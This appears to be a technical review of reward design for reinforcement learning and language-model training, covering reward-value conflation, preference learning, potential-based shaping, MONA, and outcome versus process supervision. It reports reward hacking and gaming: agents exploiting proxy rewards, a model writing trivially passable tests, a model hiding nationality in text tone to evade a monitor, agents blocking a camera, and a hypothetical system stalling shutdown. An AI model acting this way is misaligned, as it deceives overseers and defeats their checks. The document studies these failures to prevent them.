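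Let r(s) be the true reward for being in state s, and V\*(s) the state's value under the best policy. The process never ends, so Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step, and V\* measures how far future rewards are expected to exceed that average. A proxy reward r̂, the one the agent actually maximises, conflates reward and value if

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

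for every state, with c above 0, any constant k, and β above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy has the higher average. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is simply the value.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
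- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, M. The agent always returns from it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the right policy is to keep moving. On average, the agent spends 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal, and earns 99 points over those 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step forever, the lowest average of any policy.

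Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that the intermediate state earns 5.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The agent can collect the bonus of 5 at every step, but the goal's reward of 100 only about once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state makes staying there the best policy.

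Very little conflation of reward and value is enough to get that far. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 97.1 and the goal 99.0. The two values are close because an agent in the intermediate state has already left the common state, which is the slow part. When β is just over 0.02, the blend of reward and value gives the intermediate state enough reward to trap the agent. A proxy reward of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.06.

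The general theorem covers any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For a β of 0.06, the goal would have to be worth more than 2,500, but the worked example shows that the same failure can occur at a much smaller M.

The problem arises because the environment prevents the agent from visiting the high-reward state often and lets it remain in a state with a high value and a poor reward. If the agent needed only two steps on average to leave the common state, the right policy would earn 105/4, or about 26 per step, by the same proxy, and the bonus of 5 would do no harm.

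Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for this three-state environment. They also acknowledge that their definition requires the proxy to be an exact blend of reward and value, which a real proxy is unlikely to be. The theorem therefore shows that a small error can be enough, but not how often it will be.

Some evidence comes from a 2018 study, described by Marklund and colleagues, in which Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward probably gave credit for near misses too, which is a different error.

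The more serious cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist might treat obsessive handwashing by asking patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward gives the therapist credit for each short success, and it gets no more reward from a patient who is cured and leaves, it does best by never moving past the first minute. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the next milestone could cause the same problem. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI system whose user wants it to shut down. If each step towards shutdown brings a reward, the system has an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps.

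### How learning from choices causes the error

A designer who never writes a bonus can still end up with one. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that

probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ = σ(R̂(h) − R̂(h′))

where R̂ is the sum of the learned rewards in a clip and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A program then looks for the rewards that best fit the choices.

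This assumes that people ignore whatever happens after the clip ends. It is hard to believe of someone who compares two clips of a chess game, since the obvious thing to look at is the final position. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return:

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The first terms are the rewards within the clip. V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of what will follow from the last state, which may be wrong.

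If people choose this way and a program uses the older method, the reward it infers will include the value of states. For example, a person might compare two one-step clips that start in the common state, one that stays there and one that reaches the intermediate state. Because the clips start in the same state, the person's choice depends only on the values of the end states, 0 and 97.1. The older method has no V, so it can explain the choice only by giving the intermediate state a reward 97.1 points higher.

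Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Under this learned reward, an agent would earn 97.1 per step by stopping in the intermediate state and only 1.9 by following the right policy. The problem no longer depends on a huge reward at the goal, because with ε = 0.01, stopping earns more whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and the three-state example suggests that even this mixture is harmful.

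The remedy is to fit r and V together and train the agent on r alone. The person's choices between clips can distinguish r from V because V cancels when both clips end in the same state. For example, one clip might go from the common state to the intermediate state and then the goal, while another starts in the intermediate state, stays there for a step and then goes to the goal. If the person prefers the first, the only available explanation is that a step in the intermediate state is worse than a step in the common state.

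Knox and colleagues instead score each action by its advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best available action. This also lets people look ahead, but it assumes that they understand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person comparing clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it goes left. A program that knows the real layout and uses advantages will conclude that the person likes the left edge. With a bootstrapped return, the mistaken belief affects V but not the inferred reward.

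Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. A reward must be able to express the person's preferences over complete futures. The person must also judge each clip by imagining how it would continue, using the same beliefs about the agent and the environment every time. If some r and V then fit all the choices, r ranks complete futures correctly, even if those beliefs are false. In their computational tests, the method recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs.

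The second condition is stricter than it looks, because the long-run future a person imagines must not depend on where the clip ends. The condition fails if the person thinks that one wrong turn could leave the robot stuck forever but a right turn never would. With real data, some value will also remain mixed into the reward, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly.

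### Rewarding progress safely

Designers have good reason to reward intermediate states, because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may explore for a very long time before it learns anything. The added rewards need to guide the agent without changing what it should do.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the difficulty with a bicycle. The rider loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage the rider, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles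 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns the change in potential, not the potential itself. On the bicycle, with no discounting and a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer intervened.

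Adding F doesn't change which action is best, because it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Ng and colleagues also show that any other added reward, unless it only rescales the original rewards, will make the wrong policy optimal in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment can therefore safely use only these two kinds of change.

In the three-state example, the designer could even use the full values as potentials. The agent would gain 97.1 on reaching the intermediate state, nothing for staying there, and another 1.9 on reaching the goal, then lose 99.0 on returning to the common state. These changes sum to zero over a full cycle, so the right policy still averages 0.97, and stopping in the intermediate state still averages −1.

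An analyst can therefore use directly assessed utilities as potentials in a step-by-step model. For example, a surgeon's rating of each critical state can guide the learner without changing which policy is best, even if the rating is wrong, though a wrong rating may slow learning. The analyst still has to get the rewards from a source other than these ratings.

When there is no discounting and a process can end in several ways, the potential must be the same at every ending, normally zero. Otherwise, differences in potential between endings affect the total reward, and the agent may pick an ending because its potential is higher.

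The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy, because the agent can then choose well by looking only one step ahead. A rough estimate may be enough. Klassen describes a grid in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 roughly estimates the number of steps remaining, and the potential is the negative of that number. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distances or subgoals can make learning much faster.

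Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proves that adding such a bonus has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting these estimates higher by Φ(s). The learner makes the same updates either way, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions it behaves identically. The designer can therefore put a guess about value directly into the learner's initial table of values, at least when the states are few enough to list.

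It also follows that a bad potential can slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even a good potential may not help much in a large problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based and ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted them, which makes them easier to tune.

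### Using a forecast one step at a time

Potential-based shaping makes the value cancel out of the total. Another solution is to leave the value in the reward and train the agent never to add up the rewards of different steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, do this with an overseer who predicts how useful each action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns the policy

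π(s) = argmax_a [ r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a) ]

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also include the rewards from all later steps.

Suppose the overseer of the three-state example scores each action by its reward plus the value of the next state. In the intermediate state, moving scores −1 + 99.0 = 98.0 and staying scores −1 + 97.1 = 96.1. An agent that picks the action with the higher score moves to the goal, but one that adds up its scores over time would stay and collect 96.1 at every step. Whether these scores are safe therefore depends on how the agent uses them.

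Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a somewhat different problem, multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward for behaviour the designer would not want. In the multi-step version, the agent has to combine at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. A myopic agent has no reason to take the first step unless the overseer approves of it.

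They tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

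In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide it in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

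The third setting was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the myopic agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also added errors to the overseer's forecasts. With larger errors, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the job well, but a range of planning horizons still gave good results without cheating.

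The overseer's approval has to be a forecast, made without seeing the action's real outcome. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with the result when a frozen copy of the model used it to make the decision. The model began hiding signals in its summaries again, because summaries that leaked the nationality led to better decisions. Waiting for the real outcome of every action and rewarding the agent accordingly is ordinary reinforcement learning.

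Relying on forecasts that people understand also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and in January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still catch and correct.

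MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The designer has to make the steps small enough to judge, but even then the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about any one of them.

A human can't score every action in a long training run, so a learned model would often have to replace the human overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this on the camera task. In the original neural-network results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with exact approval produced no cheating and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared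 with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

### Checking a reward against whole outcomes

People find it hard to say what a single step is worth, but they can often say which of two complete outcomes is better. A designer can use these comparisons to test a reward function before training anything.

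*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares three trips. The car reaches its destination in the first, stays parked in the second, and drives well but crashes halfway in the third. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for the parked car and the crash under nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total.

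A crash penalty may look large enough until someone adds up the score for a whole trip. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, crashing halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0.

Knox and colleagues then applied, in effect, a standard gamble, with success as the best outcome, the crash as the worst and the parked car in between. Suppose a successful ten-kilometre trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Driving is as good as staying parked when the probability of success is 50/60, or five successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through its trip, this rate equals one crash every 55 kilometres. For the break-even rate to be one crash every million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million points.

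None of the nine functions, including the two that ranked the crash below the parked car, met even the drunk-driver standard mentioned earlier. One defence of these functions is that a learner facing a huge penalty may refuse to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the driving improves, or begin with a policy that already drives fairly well.

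In 13 of the 19 papers in the review, the functions also clearly rewarded habits instead of results, for example by giving points for staying near the centre of the lane or taking them away for changing lanes. Such a reward discourages the car from moving over for an erratic driver. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. These findings date from 2021, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that work on self-driving cars paid too little attention to reward design.

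The three-trip test finds particular faults. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the same idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles on them, and a program ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

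With the scores above, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This looks respectable, even though the reward function favors sending out a car with a 10% chance of crashing. The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight, so a designer should look at which pairs the rankings disagree on as well as how many.

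Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided both sides of each comparison start from the same state or the same mix of states. A designer can therefore add a safe bonus of this kind without lowering the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. Participants were given an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort when they used the coefficient. They seemed to finish sooner too, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the recorded times did not include producing the ranking.

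The "expert" was a formula that counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Real experts would be less consistent, and ranking trajectories might take them much more time than the participants saved. The number of comparisons matters too. Although 12 trajectories gave much the same scores as 1,200 on the small grid, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the coefficient predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once there were enough comparisons. Its own design runs had collected at most about 40.

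Training an agent to test each reward can take far more computation than ranking trajectories, so *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to judge learned rewards in environments with long tasks, where finding the best policy is impractical. This works only if the set of trajectories is large and varied.

The three-state example shows why variety matters. Over 102 steps, a typical run of the right policy earns 99 points of true reward and 105 of proxy reward. A run that stays in the intermediate state loses 102 points of true reward but earns 510 of proxy reward. Anyone who compared these two runs would see the fault. But a designer is unlikely to include a run that stays in the intermediate state unless some agent has already produced one. A short clip would not reveal the fault, because a clip that ends in the intermediate state looks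 like good progress.

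## Training AI systems on final outcomes or on individual steps

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can work backwards from an end-state utility. A system that learns by trial does not know them, so it has to try actions and do more of what worked. If a score arrives only at the end, it both defines the goal and is the system's only evidence about which actions were good. Such a score can define the goal perfectly and still be poor evidence about individual actions. For example, a student whose ten-page proof is marked "wrong" knows what the examiner wanted but not which line to fix.

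Language models solve problems by writing out their reasoning, so a trainer can give feedback on a whole attempt based on its final result (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision).

### Marking the answer or the working

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using grade-school problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one mistake. In one example, a model correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

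The outcome-based model was given a few worked examples and then trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model generated 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) determined the final answer.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
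|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar answers, but the outcome-based model reached them by worse reasoning. The measured rates of reasoning errors are rough, since the figure of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both human raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough, but the gap appears in both halves of the table. One advantage of training on outcomes is that a right answer takes only one to four tokens (pieces of text) to write down, while a full solution takes hundreds.

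An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right, so it estimates the value of a state. A process reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. The outcome reward model nevertheless agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier than solving the whole problem to check its answer. When they trained the outcome-based model against this reward model instead of against right answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that these results may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics bad working rarely leads to a right answer.

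*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and many more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution, so a solution with twenty steps at 0.99 scored 0.82. The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent mathematics and science exams, the model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

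The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where the solutions were identical. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps caused a result. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" adds little information, while step labels show where the error is. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training would give that model many more chances to find the reward model's mistakes.

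### Why DeepSeek relied on answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the solver itself without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that made 16 attempts at each problem. A program checked the mathematical answers and ran code against tests. An attempt earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

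A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and correct attempts earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the normalized rewards are 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the others. Training then makes every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely, regardless of what each token contributed. With this crude signal, R1-Zero's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

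DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The team also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes the project as a case study, adds that DeepSeek dropped its early attempts at process reward models partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

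The worry about reward hacking applies to learned judges, not to step feedback in general. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its errors. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes step checks in which a program applies fixed rules, so there is no learned judge to exploit. Such checks are possible only where a program can tell a good step from a bad one. In DeepSeek's mathematical problems, the answer was the part that a program could check reliably.

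Rewarding final outcomes is no safer than rewarding individual steps when the outcomes can't be checked. Tasks such as writing have no answer key, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for general tasks. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### What is valued and what helps learning

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its reward did not penalize this. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

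R1's language reward reflected what people wanted, and it would have made sense even if R1 had nothing left to learn. A label that marks the third line of a calculation as wrong may instead be there to help the system learn to get the answer right. If so, the trainer can drop the label once the system succeeds without it. But if the system is a tutor, correct steps are part of the goal, because a pupil who reads bad reasoning learns something false even when the answer is right.

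What a person values is therefore a separate question from what feedback a learner needs. Uesato and colleagues note that in computer chip design, a program can measure power consumption and area directly. The design process need not matter in itself, so step feedback is worth collecting only if it leads to better chips. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, every line has to be valid, but the available data may record only whether a referee accepted the proof.

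There is also a safety argument for process supervision. An assistant trained on its users' total satisfaction over a year could raise the total by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that scoring each action when it happens removes this incentive, as it does in MONA. But people score the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. If some means are unacceptable however well they work, the objective has to account for that through a richer outcome, a penalty or a constraint.

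### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose only the outcome matters. It might seem that a learner with no step feedback is at a severe disadvantage, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it is not. They consider a fixed set of past trajectories, each with a total score and no scores for its steps. The method looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals:

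r̂ = argmin_r Σ (r(τ) − R)²

where r(τ) is the sum of the candidate rewards along trajectory τ, and R is its recorded total. It resembles working out a café's prices from bills that show only the total. If coffee and a sandwich cost 7, coffee and soup cost 9, and a sandwich and soup cost 10, then coffee costs 3, the sandwich 4 and the soup 6. With the step rewards filled in, any method that needs them can use the data.

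For trajectories of H steps, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. For each step, state and action, we divide how often the policy reaches that combination by how often the data do, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the policy always takes an action that appears in 1% of the data, C is at least 100, and the learner needs at least 100 times as many trajectories as it would with perfect coverage.

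The data need to cover only single steps, not complete trajectories. For example, suppose a lock has 50 dials, each with two positions, and a display that shows how many are set correctly. The data come from people who set every dial at random. Each correct position appears in half the attempts, so C is 2. The complete combination appears about once in 10^15 attempts, but the learner never has to see it, because it can work out each dial's contribution from the totals and then combine the correct positions.

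Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how much extra data is needed. Replacing the step rewards with one total adds a factor of H, the number of steps, to the number of trajectories required, and they prove that no method can avoid this. The number required to come within ε of the best policy then grows as H⁴/ε². For a 50-step task, the extra factor of 50 is large, but much smaller than exponential growth would produce. It arises even in a problem with two actions whose effects are certain, because one noisy total carries less information than 50 separate rewards.

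Jia and colleagues also analyse a popular way to label steps without human judges. A program continues from each step many times and records how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose 60% of continuations started before a step succeed, and 70% of those started after it. Using 0.70 as the reward can lead to a worse policy, because it treats value as reward. The safe reward is the step's advantage, here 0.10, which measures how much the step improves on what the policy would do on average. They prove that the advantage under any policy can serve as the reward.

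### When every step has to succeed

Other results from 2026 look much worse for outcome supervision. Suppose a language model must complete every step of a task correctly and gets each one right with probability 0.9. It finishes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time and a 100-step task 0.003% of the time. With GRPO and 16 attempts per task, about 8% of groups contain a success at 50 steps, and about one group in 2,350 does at 100. In the other groups, every attempt gets the same reward, so comparing them provides no learning signal.

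Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. If each of H steps succeeds independently with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update (its expected size relative to its random variation) shrinks in proportion to p^(H/2). Averaging over n attempts improves the ratio only by a factor of √n, so n must grow in proportion to 1/p^H to compensate. For p = 0.9, 1/p^H is about 194 at 50 steps and 37,600 at 100.

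These results do not contradict the earlier theorems, because the bounds in those theorems depend on C. A perfect policy always completes the last step with everything correct, while the current model does so about 0.5% of the time. If the state records whether everything has gone right so far, C is at least the ratio of these two rates, which is about 194 before rounding, and about 37,600 for the longer task. For a given level of coverage, using outcomes is only modestly worse than using individual steps, but coverage gets exponentially worse as the task gets longer. Emadi (2026) makes this point explicitly in *The Critical Horizon* and says that the result of Jia and colleagues therefore does not apply.

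Coverage can also look good when learning is impractical. Without the lock's display, people learn only whether the lock opened. Each correct position still appears in half the attempts, and C is still 2, but nearly every attempt fails, so the results give almost no information about which positions are correct. Ren and Xie prove that when success requires every step to succeed, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage.

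The earlier method fails here because the result is no longer a sum of rewards for separate dials. We can restore the sum by adding a flag to the state that records whether every dial so far is right. The reward is then 1 for setting the last dial correctly when the flag shows no earlier mistakes, and 0 otherwise. However, this state augmentation only moves the difficulty into the coverage term C, which rises from 2 to about 10^15 because just one random attempt in 10^15 sets every dial correctly.

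Early steps are hard to assess even when some attempts succeed. Emadi studies processes in which each later stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work, as when a factory polishes or mixes its products. If a share η of the signal survives each stage, n final results can assess steps up to about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

stages from the end, where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers, a chip factory can look back about 47 stages, which is not quite enough for a 50-stage process. Testing ten times as many wafers adds only 14 stages. A small change in the blurring matters more, since η = 0.90 extends the limit to 72.

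Intermediate checks are a more effective remedy. If a trainer checks the 100-step task every ten steps, the model completes each ten-step section 35% of the time, so successes and failures are both common. Emadi shows that when all stages blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks best protect the step that is hardest to assess.

### Milestones and tool calls

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A program detects milestones from changes in the game, such as picking up an object or heating it, so nobody has to label steps. In ordinary GRPO training, 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task and received no reward. At the worst point, over 40% of the repeated actions that the researchers tracked were rewarded in one attempt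 and penalized in another, in identical situations.

The BEACON method rewards every action that leads up to a completed milestone and gives larger rewards to actions closer to it. It compares each section of an attempt only with sections of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a mistake in the kitchen at the end does not count against finding the right cupboard at the start. BEACON also keeps the usual reward for completing the whole task.

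In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions through long series of searches, where milestones are less obvious. After each search or page view, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given what the agent has found. The gap d is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A tool call that changes the gap from d to d′ receives a reward of log(d/d′). Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent cannot increase it with redundant searches.

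The table compares both methods with GRPO using outcomes alone. The first four rows show the percentage of tasks completed, and the last two show scores on a set of difficult research questions.

| Task | Model | Outcomes only | With added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, short tasks | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 76.7 | 96.8 |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.5 | 92.9 |
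| WebShop (online shopping) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 75.6 |
| ScienceWorld (virtual experiments) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, 4 billion | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, 30 billion | 36.4 | 42.6 |

In ALFWorld, the added rewards helped most on long tasks, as the theory predicts. A task counted as long if even a perfect player needed more than seven steps, which is short compared with the 50- and 100-step examples. The models were also small, and a stronger model that succeeded more often from the start would have less to gain. The search agents faced a more demanding test, with up to 60 tool calls, and improved less.

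Tao and colleagues also found that too much step feedback lowers performance. As they increased its weight, the smaller model's score rose from 33.6 to 35.6 and then fell to 31.1. They also gave each call some credit for progress in the next few calls, since a search may only list the page that a later call opens. Sharing credit over a moderate number of calls helped, but the longest setting scored 28.9, below training on outcomes alone. They trained each variation only once, so small differences mean little. The method needs a short, known answer whose probability the frozen model can calculate.

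Fu and colleagues tried partial credit on mathematics problems that a model almost never solved. They extracted intermediate results from one reference solution per problem and rewarded each section of an attempt for the new results it reached. The model made progress on these problems when trained with partial credit, but none when trained on outcomes alone.

### When step rewards leave the goal unchanged

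Better scores on the final task show that these rewards helped in particular cases. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition under which step rewards do not change the goal. For each history h, let A_process(h) be the set of actions that lead to the highest expected total of step rewards from then on, and A_outcome(h) the set that leads to the best expected outcome. Any policy that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if

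A_process(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h) for every history h

The step rewards can have any size, as long as every action they rank first is also best for the outcome. A tie for first place fails this condition if it includes a worse action, because the learner might choose that action. Potential-based shaping meets the condition.

Giving a point for every correct step can favour a method that is less likely to get the whole solution right. Suppose a model can solve a 100-step problem in two ways. The first method gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The second gets all 100 steps right half the time and gets ten wrong the other half. The first earns 99 points on average and the second 95, so the step rewards favour the first. But the first gets every step right only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for the second.

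Fu and colleagues designed their partial credit to avoid this by awarding all the points to any attempt that reaches the final answer, whatever route it takes. They prove that the best policies are then the same as when only outcomes are rewarded, provided some policy can reach the answer every time. If none can, partial credit can favour a policy that never solves the problem. On a problem worth ten points, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 5 points, while one that always collects six points but never finishes averages 6.

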